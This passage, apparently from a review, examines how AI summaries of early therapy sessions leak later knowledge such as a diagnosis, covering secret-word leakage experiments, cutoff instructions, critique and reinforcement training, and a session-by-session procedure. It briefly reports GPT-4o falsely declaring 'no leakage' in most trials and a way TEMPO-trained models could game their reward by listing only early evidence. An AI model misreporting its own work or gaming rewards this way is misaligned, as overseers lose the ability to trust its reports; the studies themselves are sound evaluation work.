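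These figures don't estimate the leakage rate of a therapy summary. Ling wanted to know why models ask poor questions, and used only cases that the model could solve from the complete record. The facts could also include test results from late in the case, whereas a summary of session 1 can only draw on what came up in that session, which may be less revealing. But the experiment shows that a selection of true statements can convey most of a diagnosis, even when the diagnosis is hidden from the selector, because the selector can work it out. If a therapist deleted the psychiatrist's letter but left the partner's account from session 3 in the file, the model could still work out the diagnosis and choose facts that point to it.

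### From a complaint to a symptom

Clinicians distinguish "poor sleep" from "reduced need for sleep". A person with insomnia wants to sleep and can't, whereas a person in a hypomanic episode may feel rested after a few hours. "Reduced need for sleep" is the standard phrase in descriptions of hypomania, so a model that has just processed the psychiatrist's letter is more likely to use it, and so to record an ordinary complaint as a diagnostic criterion.

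Zhu and colleagues found a similar tidying-up in the part of their audit that covered simulated laboratory tests. They took real results that were atypical for the patient's eventual diagnosis, such as a normal value where most patients with that illness have an abnormal one, and counted how often a simulating model replaced them with the typical result. One model did so for 61% of these results when given the retrospective history and the diagnosis, and for 39% when given only the patient's sex and main complaint. Three other models also did so more often with the history and diagnosis, by 8 to 14 percentage points. This was a secondary analysis, and the simulated results were still less revealing overall than the real ones. Unlike these simulators, a model that summarises a transcript is given the client's actual words, which should keep its summary closer to them.

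### Certainty and blame

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) includes an experiment on how a model's confidence depends on what someone has already told it. The researchers gave models the clinical evidence about a patient in intensive care and a prior estimate of the risk that the patient would need ventilation within 24 hours. They set the prior at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and asked for an updated estimate. With the same evidence, higher priors produced higher updated estimates. In 70.4% of patient snapshots, the estimate never fell as the prior rose. Misleading priors could make the predictions less accurate.

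A good forecaster would use a prior, but the psychiatrist's letter acts like a prior close to 100%, which nobody had at session 1. The comparison is limited because the models in the experiment received the number as an earlier belief and were free to use it. The therapist, by requesting the view at session 1, in effect asks the model to set the letter aside.

*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find the passages in news articles that bias a reader, lists typical signs of hindsight: claims that the outcome was obvious, blame that depends on its having been predictable, and early warnings quoted without the uncertainty that surrounded them. It exempts retrospective analysis that admits the earlier uncertainty. The same admission separates the therapist's dated addendum from the hypomania sentence. Hindsight is less explicit in clinical prose than it tends to be in journalism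 ("anyone could have seen this coming"). "Consistent with hypomania" may mean that the writer suspects hypomania or merely that nothing has ruled it out, and a model can move from one sense to the other without using any wording that such a list would catch.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias, which changes how likely an outcome seems to have been, from outcome bias, which changes how good the decision seems. A supervisory report could state that nobody could have foreseen hypomania in session 1 and still call the sleep diary a poor choice because of what followed.

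Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used a language model to judge clinical decisions and had to guard against hindsight. Several AI systems worked through 300 cases, mostly hospital admissions, and decided on tests, treatment and discharge at each stage using only the evidence available so far. The judging model also had the final diagnosis, which helped it detect missed risks. Its instructions were to assess each decision on the evidence of the time, accept any defensible alternative, and not penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. It rated 50.0% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians whose ratings served as the reference standard.

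The clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so outcome bias does not readily explain the difference. The judge was also generally severe, giving its top mark for clinical validity to only 6 of 2,735 hospital decisions. Running the same judge without the diagnosis would show how much its severity depends on that information. Clinicians' ratings are not a consistent standard either. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

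### A secret word in a story

A diagnosis is relevant to the session it explains, so it isn't surprising that a model uses it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested the more basic question of whether information in the context affects writing that doesn't need it, after the model has been explicitly told to leave it out.

Researchers put a secret word in a writer model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sets before a conversation begins, and told the model not to mention, refer to or hint at the word. They then asked it for a short story of five to eight paragraphs. The 15 secret words were a mix of concrete ("violin"), abstract ("patience") and neutral ("Tuesday"). A second model, by default another copy of the writer, tried to identify the secret word. In the main test, this guesser saw two stories written with different secret words and had to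 pick the one written with a given word, so random guessing would score 50%. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick the first story whatever it contains.

No story contained its secret word, but the guessers still picked the right story 79.3% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 77.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.9% for Grok 4. For "violin", the story was about a slender stringed instrument and its bow, and for "lighthouse", it was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the guesser had up to 20 attempts to name the word without being given options, and it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials for Opus.

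The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 41.9% and 44.6%. Holtzman and West count this as leakage too, arguing that a guesser who is reliably wrong must be reacting to something in the text. The evidence for these two models is weaker. Gemini's result was only just significant, and Opus and DeepSeek scored 43.3% and 50.0% when they read GPT-5.4's stories. The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each model's 420 trials draw on the same few stories. Fifteen words form 105 pairs, and each pair is tested in both orders and for both words. However, the result held up with two other sets of 15 words. With nouns drawn at random from a list of fairly common English words, the four strongest leakers still scored between 60.0% and 69.5%.

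A stricter instruction told the models to avoid any theme, image or word choice that someone could associate with the secret. For every model but DeepSeek, the guesser's score then fell well below chance, to 25.0% for Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. The models avoided the secret so thoroughly that the guesser usually mistook the other story for the one containing it. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. Someone who knows that the writer is avoiding a subject can reverse the guess and recover much of the signal. The instruction did help hide the exact word, which guessers named in 2 of 210 trials instead of 45.

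Under the sterner instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret. When the secret was "lighthouse", it chose a hospital waiting room. A reader with the whole set could therefore have identified that secret because the usual lighthouse was missing.

Similarly, in a clinical summary, a model told to avoid hypomania might leave out the sleep complaint or describe the client as merely tired. A supervisor would then see less evidence from session 1 than the therapist had. This would distort the record as much as including later knowledge does, but in the therapist's favour.

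### Why stories leaked and short jokes did not

Holtzman and West repeated the test with other kinds of writing, using the original instruction not to reveal the word. The table shows the guessers' accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50.

| Writer | Stories | Long jokes | Five-paragraph essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
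| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

Short jokes didn't reveal the secret because the models barely varied them. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Jokes with a long set-up did leak the secret for several models. The essays were about 380 words long and the stories about 450, so length can't explain why most of the essays stayed near chance. Holtzman and West suggest that the fixed structure of introduction, three arguments and conclusion left less room for the secret. Llama's essays were the exception, but they fit this suggestion because they leaked the secret through the choice of topic, the one thing the structure left open. When the secret was "violin", Llama wrote about the power of live music.

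Their explanation starts with the many small decisions a story requires. The writer must choose a place, a name, an occupation and a source of trouble, often from several options that are about equally good. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier piece of text affects a model's next word. To avoid a word, the model has to attend to it, and the word can then tip a nearly balanced decision. Models trained as assistants also add little randomness of their own. If the prompt contains only a secret and a one-line task, the secret is one of the few things that can break a tie.

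Two further results are consistent with this account. When Holtzman and West told the models to focus on a second, decoy word, the guesser's accuracy on Llama's real secret fell to chance (51%), while its accuracy on the decoy was 71%. Most other models showed a partial shift, and Sonnet showed none. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) showed no detectable leakage, but the guesser reached 84% accuracy on one with 70 billion, possibly because larger models attend better to their instructions and write more varied stories. All this evidence comes from finished texts, so the account of what happens inside the models remains a hypothesis.

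### From secret words to clinical notes

None of the models in these experiments wrote a clinical note, and Holtzman and West expect more constrained writing to leak less. A session summary is constrained by its fixed subject, its usually fixed headings and stock phrases such as "No current risk reported". The file is also long, so a diagnosis is a small part of what the model reads, whereas the prompts in the experiments contained little besides the secret word.

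Other differences suggest that clinical summaries could leak more. Therapists don't normally tell a model to hide the diagnosis, and when Holtzman and West left out the secrecy instruction, the guesser scored 97% to 100% for four of the five main models. A therapist would probably paste the file into the chat as a user's message, and secrets placed there leaked more than secrets in the system prompt, up to 93.6% for DeepSeek.

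The most important difference is that a rigid outline can exclude a violin because it is irrelevant to an essay's argument, whereas a diagnosis bears directly on what belongs under the heading "Assessment". The ventilation experiment asked for a single number, a stricter format than any essay, and that number still changed with the prior. Fixed headings would therefore probably be better at keeping stray imagery out of a summary than at keeping hindsight out of its conclusions. The therapist's model would also still select which remarks go under "Presenting problem".

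Newer models may behave differently. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published tests on 20 models released up to September 2026 and found that 44% of the reported effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. They also found that models now seldom leak private details into meeting summaries, which suggests they have become better at withholding a fact when told to. But the models' choice of supposedly random numbers has become even less random, and a lack of randomness is part of Holtzman and West's explanation.

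The audit by Chen and colleagues offers a partial check from clinical research. It includes a separate pass to record claims that were invented or not yet available when an AI system made its decision. In a session summary, such a pass would catch the diagnosis if it were stated outright, but would miss a true remark chosen because it later proved important.

The two-choice test could be adapted to catch both. Researchers would prepare two versions of a treatment file that are identical up to the end of session 2. One would continue with the partner's visit and the bipolar II letter, the other with sessions that trace the sleeplessness to the trouble at work. A model would summarise session 1 from each file, and readers would try to match the summaries to the endings. If the later sessions had no influence, the readers would be right half the time. The two endings would have to make different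 early remarks important. If both endings centred on sleep, both summaries could leave out the sister, and readers would have no difference to notice.

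## Telling or training a model to ignore later information

The easiest way to keep session 4 out of a summary of session 1 is for the therapist to add an instruction to the request, such as "use only what was known by session 1". The file doesn't change, so the psychiatrist's letter stays in the context. For each statement it might write, the model has to work out whether the therapist could have known it at the time, and then write as though the later information did not exist.

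How well a model ignores a later fact may depend on where the fact comes from. The model learned remembered facts from its training text, so editing the file can't remove them. Supplied facts are in the context because somebody put them there, and they include the psychiatrist's letter and nearly everything else about a private client. Most experiments on cutoff instructions concern remembered facts, because they test whether a model can answer a question as of 2015 without using what it learned about 2016. Their results therefore apply only partly to therapy files.

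### Two ways to word the instruction

For the invented case, the therapist could tell the model what date to assume: "Assume today is the day of session 1. Summarise the session." Or the therapist could forbid the use of later information: "Use only information the therapist had by the end of session 1. Do not use later sessions, letters or questionnaires. Summarise the session."

Both versions set the same cutoff, but the first leaves the model to infer the rule. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two styles on questions about world events and found consistently less leakage with explicit prohibitions than with implied dates. The same instruction also worked better before the question than after it. Since the alternatives mean the same thing, Ding and colleagues conclude that the models respond to surface phrasing and have no stable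 notion of a cutoff. However, their prompts were only a few sentences long, and nobody knows whether an instruction still works best at the start when forty pages of notes follow it.

Naming the session in the prohibition is probably better than naming the diagnosis, because some models in the secret-word experiments conspicuously avoided a forbidden subject.

### How well instructions work on remembered facts

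Ding and colleagues took their questions from the test in *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which has four tasks. The model predicts a technology company's share price a year after the cutoff, gives the exact date of an unforeseeable event after the cutoff, writes five facts about a Wikipedia topic, or lists notable computer science papers from before the cutoff. For the first two tasks, the researchers first checked that the model could give the right answer when no cutoff applied, because a model can't leak what it never learned. They counted a predicted share price as leaked if it was within 3% of the real one.

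The table gives the leakage rate, which here means the percentage of requests whose answer contained any later information. The first figure in each pair is for a plain prompt, which in most tasks only set an imagined date. The second is for a prompt that also forbade later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
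| Event one week after the cutoff | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event one year after the cutoff | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| List of papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

Telling the model not to use later information helped a good deal when it had to give a single answer, except for Gemini on event dates. The instruction made almost no difference when the model had to write several statements, which is the task closest to writing a session summary. On average, about a third of the papers in each list were published too late, with or without the instruction.

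A model can also have a low leakage rate because its answers are useless, so Liu and colleagues also measured answer quality for every task except event dates, where the only proper answer is "I don't know". For share prices, they compared the model's forecasts with those of human analysts. GPT-4o's forecasts differed from the analysts' by an average of about $72 with the plain prompt and $491 with the prohibition. Some of its answers must therefore have counted as free of leakage only because they were wild guesses, far from the real price. Gemini's average difference rose only from $78 to $85. On the Wikipedia task, accuracy barely changed.

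Liu and colleagues also tried the prompt "Let's think step by step", which gave mixed results. The best approach overall was to ask the model afterwards whether it had used later information and have it revise its answer if so. This cut Claude's leakage on events a week away to 2.7%, but didn't help with Wikipedia facts. On the lists of papers, GPT-4o output "no leakage" in 161 of 294 trials, although about 80% of the lists contained some.

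Events a week after the cutoff leaked far more often than events a year after it. The problem may be smaller in weekly therapy, because the models had to recall when each event happened, whereas a therapy file usually has the date of each session at the top of the note. All three models are long superseded, but Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in newer ones. GPT-5.4, which has also since been replaced, leaked 49.6% of event dates when the cutoff was a day before the event and 7.2% when it was 30 days before.

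### When the later fact only shapes the answer

*ExAnte* mostly tests whether models state later facts outright. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also covers answers that depend on a later fact without stating it. One of its questions is in which year the Tokyo Olympics took place, with a cutoff in 2018. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, but a model that still uses its knowledge of the pandemic will answer 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to detect without a cue that its answer depends on a later event.

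Telling a model to ignore later information worked in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked for the later fact directly, but in about 19.2% when the later fact only influenced the answer. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way, on 15% or less.

Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step does not replace that training. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered GPT-4o's success on such questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events the model was supposed to ignore. GPT-4o's success rose to 66.4% when it restated its cutoff in one sentence and then recalled a few relevant facts with their dates before answering. The same steps raised the success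 of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from 61.6% to 70.2%. A therapist could similarly ask the model to state the session cutoff and list the relevant entries from session 1 before it writes, though even the best of these prompts failed on more than a quarter of the questions.

An answer that appears to follow the instruction doesn't prove that the model ignored what it knew, either. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time. The researchers argue that even a drop in accuracy after 2010 would not have shown that the model had set its knowledge aside,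 because it could have been imitating a less accurate forecaster.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also offer a useful test: part of a task is at risk if knowing what happened next would change an analyst's answer. Copying a name or figure from a document is usually safe, unlike deciding what is relevant, important or a risk. By this test, "slept badly" is a fairly safe line in the session 1 summary, but later information could influence the choice of presenting problem, the therapist's understanding of the case and the risk assessment.

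### Training on critiques

Because instructions are unreliable, Ding and colleagues tried to train the model to ignore information from after the cutoff. Whether an answer is good depends on that cutoff. "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is fine in an answer dated 2023 but leaks later information in one dated 2020. If the model is trained in the obvious way, by imitating good answers to many questions, it never sees a leak or an explanation of why it is one.

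They therefore trained the model to critique answers. Each training example contains a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, which may use information from after the cutoff. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, writes a short critique that points out anything nobody could have known at the cutoff, explains why, and ends with a verdict of right or wrong. The smaller model learns to produce that critique. It later answers questions without writing a critique, but they hope the habit of checking dates will carry over.

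The critiques distinguish a plan from its fulfilment. With a cutoff of 1 January 2020, an answer may state that the Olympic torch relay was due to begin in March, but not that it began. Similarly, a summary of session 1 may state that the therapist considered a referral, but not that the therapist later made it.

The results below are in per cent. The event figures are averages over cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event.

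| Model and method | Event dates leaked | Wikipedia claims leaked | Wikipedia claims accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction only | 76.8 | 21.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on good answers | 35.5 | 20.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 0.8 | 14.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction only | 69.8 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on good answers | 20.8 | 16.3 | 71.0 |
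| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on critiques | 5.8 | 11.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4, instruction only | 22.3 | 13.3 | 81.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, instruction only | 20.5 | 16.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, instruction only | 42.0 | 15.8 | 79.8 |

The results in the event column probably look better than they are, because every event happened after the cutoff and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score a perfect zero. The Wikipedia columns are more informative. In those, critique training removed between a third and a half of the leakage. It didn't reduce accuracy, but only claims with support from before the cutoff count as accurate, so replacing a leaked claim with any true older one raises the score. In a published example about the actress Emma Watson, with a cutoff of January 2011, the trained model no longer mentioned her 2014 appointment as a UN ambassador, but two of its five facts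 were that she was 20 years old and that she was a British actress. A session summary that became cautious in this way would contain no hindsight, but it would also contain little information.

When Ding and colleagues replaced the date-aware critiques with critiques of factual accuracy alone, leakage on the Wikipedia task went back up to 22.0%, the level of the untrained model. A late fact is usually true, so ordinary fact-checking will usually miss it, and training a model only to avoid falsehoods doesn't teach it to leave the fact out.

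### Rewarding restraint

Zhang and Stadie (2026), who had both worked on the definition of leakage that the first section adapted to session summaries, used reinforcement learning in *TEMPO*. In this method, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned the higher reward. For each question, the model writes several answers, each with a numbered list of dated evidence, reasoning that refers to the list, and a prediction. A second model checks whether the dates are plausible and counts the items from after the cutoff.

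If any answer in the group contains a late item, the whole group is scored on leakage alone. An answer with n late items scores exp(−0.5n), which is 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one late item and 0.37 for two. The reward depends on how good the predictions are only when every answer in the group is clean. If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight will be clean only 43% of the time. Zhang and Stadie chose this rule because adding the two rewards would let the model make up for a leak with a better prediction, and knowing the outcome improves predictions.

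The table compares each of two open models under an instruction alone with the same model after training on three forecasting tasks. Leakage is the percentage of claims that cite later information, and the prediction score runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Qwen3-30B: leakage | Qwen3-30B: score | Qwen3.5-35B: leakage | Qwen3.5-35B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares | 5.4 → 2.5 | 0.584 → 0.625 | 12.7 → 2.4 | 0.690 → 0.630 |
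| Athletes' salaries | 8.1 → 3.7 | 0.607 → 0.658 | 11.9 → 1.7 | 0.558 → 0.631 |
| Court cases | 2.2 → 0.7 | 0.757 → 0.804 | 2.1 → 0.6 | 0.675 → 0.741 |

Leakage fell in all six comparisons, and predictions got worse in only one. Zhang and Stadie attribute that decline to the untrained model's use of share prices from after the cutoff. TimeSPEC, which checks and rewrites answers without any training, leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six comparisons.

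The trained models also predicted 14% to 45% better than untrained ones did on events too recent for them to have known about. Zhang and Stadie take this as a sign of genuine prediction from valid evidence. But the reward penalises only late items in the evidence list, so a model could learn to list early evidence while still using its memory of the outcome to choose which evidence to include. That would also beat the comparison group. A session 1 summary could have the same fault if it contained only true early remarks about sleep, selected because of what later sessions revealed.

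Most therapists could not use either method themselves, because both require access to a model's internal values and thousands of examples with known dates. Developers could use them, as perhaps could a large clinic that runs its own open model. No one has tested whether a model that has learned to disregard remembered facts will also disregard a letter in its context. The letter's printed date might make it easier to disregard, although having the letter in context might make that harder.

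### When training memory matters in clinical work

Facts learned in training do matter when the case is public. A lecturer might ask a model to summarise the first session of a published case for a seminar, or a researcher might test a summarising tool on case reports from journals. If the report was in the training data, the model may have learned how the treatment ended, even if the context contains only session 1. The same applies to a client whose later life was in the news.

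Changing names may not prevent this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from the transcript of a company's call with investors, then gave it to GPT-4o, which still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the right quarter of 2018. An unusual case history probably offers just as many clues, although far less is written about most published cases than about a listed company.

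One can ask the model how the case ended without giving it a cutoff date. If it answers correctly, any summary it writes of the early sessions is suspect. Failure to answer is only weak reassurance, because a different prompt might still elicit the outcome. Testing on cases published after the model's release is safer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the limit because developers' announced training cutoffs are unreliable, and models sometimes have information about events from a few months after those cutoffs.

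### Facts that are in the file

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured remembered and supplied facts separately. They used public claims, many from 2020, that human fact-checkers had already judged true or false, along with web pages about each claim. To test for remembered outcomes, they had the model Qwen3-14B judge the claims without any pages, first as written and then with the names hidden. Hiding the names lowered its confidence in "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" from 100% to 0%, and lowered the share of all true claims that it judged true from 42% to 13%. GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, showed no such fall, so hiding the names had mostly cut off Qwen3-14B's access to remembered information and not just made the claims harder to judge.

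For supplied facts, Lu and Setiawan dated the web pages where they could, then gave the model either only pages from before the claim or pages from any date. Accuracy was 78.2% with the early pages and 84.4% with all of them. Much of that gap is unrelated to hindsight, because for 54% of the claims they found no page that was demonstrably early, so the model had nothing to read in the early-pages condition. Among the remaining claims, the gap was 3.1 percentage points. This is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the early set also leaves out pages that could not be dated. In a second collection, where few pages were late, the gap was negligible.

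They then told the model to use only the evidence provided. The advantage from late pages did not shrink, and on a score that gives equal weight to true and false claims, it grew from 7.9 to 9.0 points. The increase is small and may be noise, but it makes sense because the instruction discourages the model from relying on memory and so makes it rely more on the pages, including late ones. Similarly, "Use only the client's file" may well reduce invention, but it still allows the model to use the psychiatrist's letter as evidence. To have any chance of preventing hindsight, the instruction has to name the cutoff as well as the file.

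Training may involve a similar trade-off. When Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier built on the same model to rely less on remembered outcomes, late pages affected it more. The classifier's advantage in recognising true claims rose from 1.5 to 9.7 points, although the results varied a lot between runs.

A cutoff instruction asks the model to disregard something it has already processed, and other experiments suggest that this is difficult. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes a test with sentences such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day still influenced the model's predictions. The odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were roughly 2 to 10 times as high as in a version where Thursday was the day of a dinner. The correction failed to cancel the first statement completely, though this doesn't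 mean that the models usually gave the wrong day.

The researchers also looked at how the old value reached the answer. In six models, blocking the answer from drawing directly on the withdrawn sentence made no difference. The influence disappeared only when they also blocked everything after that sentence, because the value had already affected how the models processed the later text, including the correction itself. A diagnosis at the top of a therapy file could similarly affect how a model processes the session notes below it, even if the model then disregards the diagnosis itself.

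Asking a model to think more before it answers can worsen hindsight bias if the model can see the outcome. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether models make less biased decisions if they first state the relevant rules of good practice. This helped with most biases but worsened hindsight bias, because the models came up with rules that justified the outcome they had just read about. Another version of the method, ProbeAX, reduced hindsight bias, and the researchers also suggest hiding signs of the outcome. If a supervisor asks a model what good practice required in session 1 and the bipolar diagnosis is in the file, the model could put screening for hypomania first on its list.

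Models also differ in how they respond when told to disregard something. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description changed models' ratings of how unpleasant a task was. When told to treat that wording as cosmetic, a Gemini and a Grok model still showed the effect, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether. This setting is very different from clinical notes, but the result is a reason to retest an instruction after changing models.

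*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* includes an instruction that warns the model that an earlier assessment may be wrong or outdated and is not evidence about the patient's present state. Another tells the model to form its own view of the current evidence before it reviews the earlier assessment. A therapist could adapt the second instruction by asking the model for its view of session 1 before it considers the later notes. But if everything is sent in one request, the psychiatrist's letter is already in the model's context when it starts writing, whatever order the instruction prescribes.

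## Writing session by session: the staged-treatment constraint

A therapist can keep the psychiatrist's letter out of the model's context by having the model finish the summary of session 1 before it receives the letter. The staged-treatment constraint extends this to a whole case. The model writes up the sessions in the order they took place and bases each stage's assessment and plan only on what was available by then.

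The name "staged-treatment constraint" has no settled source, and researchers describe much the same rule in different words. *ASCENT* (2026), a test of diagnostic reasoning, splits medical exam questions into steps and asks for an impression at each one, using only the findings so far. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information visible at the time of the query. The closest example using real records comes from cancer care. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat into six phases, from first investigations to follow-up. They then tested 30 language models, giving them only the evidence available at each decision point.

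Forensic scientists have a similar rule for people, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner following it studies the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because of the Mayfield case, in which circular reasoning contributed to a wrong identification. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for all forensic experts, who should form an opinion on the primary evidence before they read anything else about the case. The rule is a good model for therapy records because it covers even information that is relevant to the task. The psychiatrist's letter is highly relevant to the client, and the only objection to using it is that it came after session 1.

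### The procedure

Let a(e) be the availability time of an entry e in the file, and let T(k) be the cutoff of session k. The permitted record for session k is then

R(k) = { e : a(e) ≤ T(k) }

R(k) can only grow from one session to the next. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the file into entries and give each one an availability time.
2. Sort the entries by that time and set a cutoff for each session, normally the end of the session.
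3. Open a new conversation with the model and give it R(k) and a fixed template, but nothing else.
4. Have the model write the assessment and plan for session k.
5. Check the draft against R(k), sign and date it, lock it, and save a list of the entries that the model received.
6. Repeat from step 3 for session k+1.

A document that mixes information from different dates needs splitting into single facts in step 1. The extraction prompt in *CliniCIRCA* suits this job because it requires self-contained events, keeps negations, and rules out correcting the note or adding clinical interpretation.

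Step 5 depends on the therapist, who may know how the case ended, so they should correct only what conflicts with the permitted record. If they remember wondering about the client's mood in session 1 but didn't write it down or mention it at the time, the memory may come from hindsight and belongs in a later, separately dated document.

In the invented case, the procedure would run as follows:

| Session | New in the permitted record | What the locked summary can contain |
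|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor sleep, "I just can't switch off", the argument with her sister, trouble at work, the sleep diary | Poor sleep of unclear cause, strain at home and at work, a sleep diary as the plan |
| 2 | Nothing of note | No change in the assessment |
| 3 | The partner's account of a week with hardly any sleep and a lot of energy | Hypomania as a possibility that needs assessment, and whatever plan the therapist noted that day |
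| 4 | The psychiatrist's letter | The diagnosis of bipolar II disorder, with its source and date |

Even if the restless week fell before session 1, it first appears in the summary of session 3.

### A chronological narrative is different

A therapist could give the model the whole file and ask it to "describe the treatment session by session, using only what was known at each point". The result might have the same headings in the same order as the staged summaries, but only the instruction would keep the psychiatrist's letter from influencing the text about session 1. The treatment plans in PsychEval have this weakness, since a model wrote them in chronological order with access to the finished case report.

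With staged writing, a supervisor can check the saved list of entries to confirm that the letter was not among them, so nobody has to trust that the model ignored it.

A single long chat can also satisfy the constraint if the therapist pastes in session 1, gets the summary, and only then pastes in session 2. But asking for a better version of the first summary after that breaks the constraint, because the chat now contains later sessions. This is why step 3 calls for a new conversation.

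Limiting the input does not stop a model from inventing things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the models no later evidence and scored how well their answers avoided claims the visible record did not support. The averages ranged from 73.5 to 95.5 out of 100. A model that has read only session 1 might still write "early signs of hypomania" based on its general knowledge rather than on the client's later sessions.

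### Which date to trust

Some record-keeping products already let therapists limit what the model receives. In Sessions Health's *AI Treatment Summary*, the therapist chooses a date range and the software drafts an overview of the treatment for a consultation, transfer or discharge. Whether a range that ends with session 1 matches R(1) depends on which date the software uses.

Record systems may store both when an event happened and when someone entered it, but neither is quite the availability time. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a guide to preparing hospital data for prediction models, advises extracting both times wherever they differ. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the time the system stored the entry, because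 other timestamps are imperfect guides to when anyone knew something.

Ramadan and colleagues found that researchers often get this wrong. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome during a hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnostic billing codes from that same stay, which hospitals finalise only after the patient leaves. Ramadan's team then built their own models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone. These scored up to 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care" were among the strongest predictors. Even the flag that marks a condition as present on admission offers little protection, because coders assign it after discharge.

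Storage time is a cautious choice for therapy records too. It keeps out anything that entered the file after the cutoff, but it also drops a remark from session 1 that the therapist typed up a week later. If there is a transcript, little is lost. Otherwise, the therapist can reasonably include a late note finished before session 2, since they had probably learned nothing new about the client in between. A note finished after the psychiatrist's letter arrived is much riskier, for the reasons given in the section on source documents.

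Some entries have no time at all, or only a day. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes admitting such an entry only when other metadata prove that it came before the cutoff. A questionnaire dated only to the day of session 3 would stay out of the session 3 summary unless the system's log showed that the client had completed it before the session ended.

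### Fields that did not exist yet

A document can have the right date and still contain a field that somebody filled in later. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, check availability field by field. Their subjects are AI agents that build statistical models to predict which patients will die in hospital and can choose which parts of the record to use. Each field j has a label:

A(j) = 1 if the field existed by the time of the prediction, and 0 if it did not

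A field computed from other fields gets the lowest label among its sources, so one late source makes the whole field late. The check rejects any field with no declared origin. The fields that fail include length of stay, procedures, laboratory results from later in the stay, and diagnoses not present on admission.

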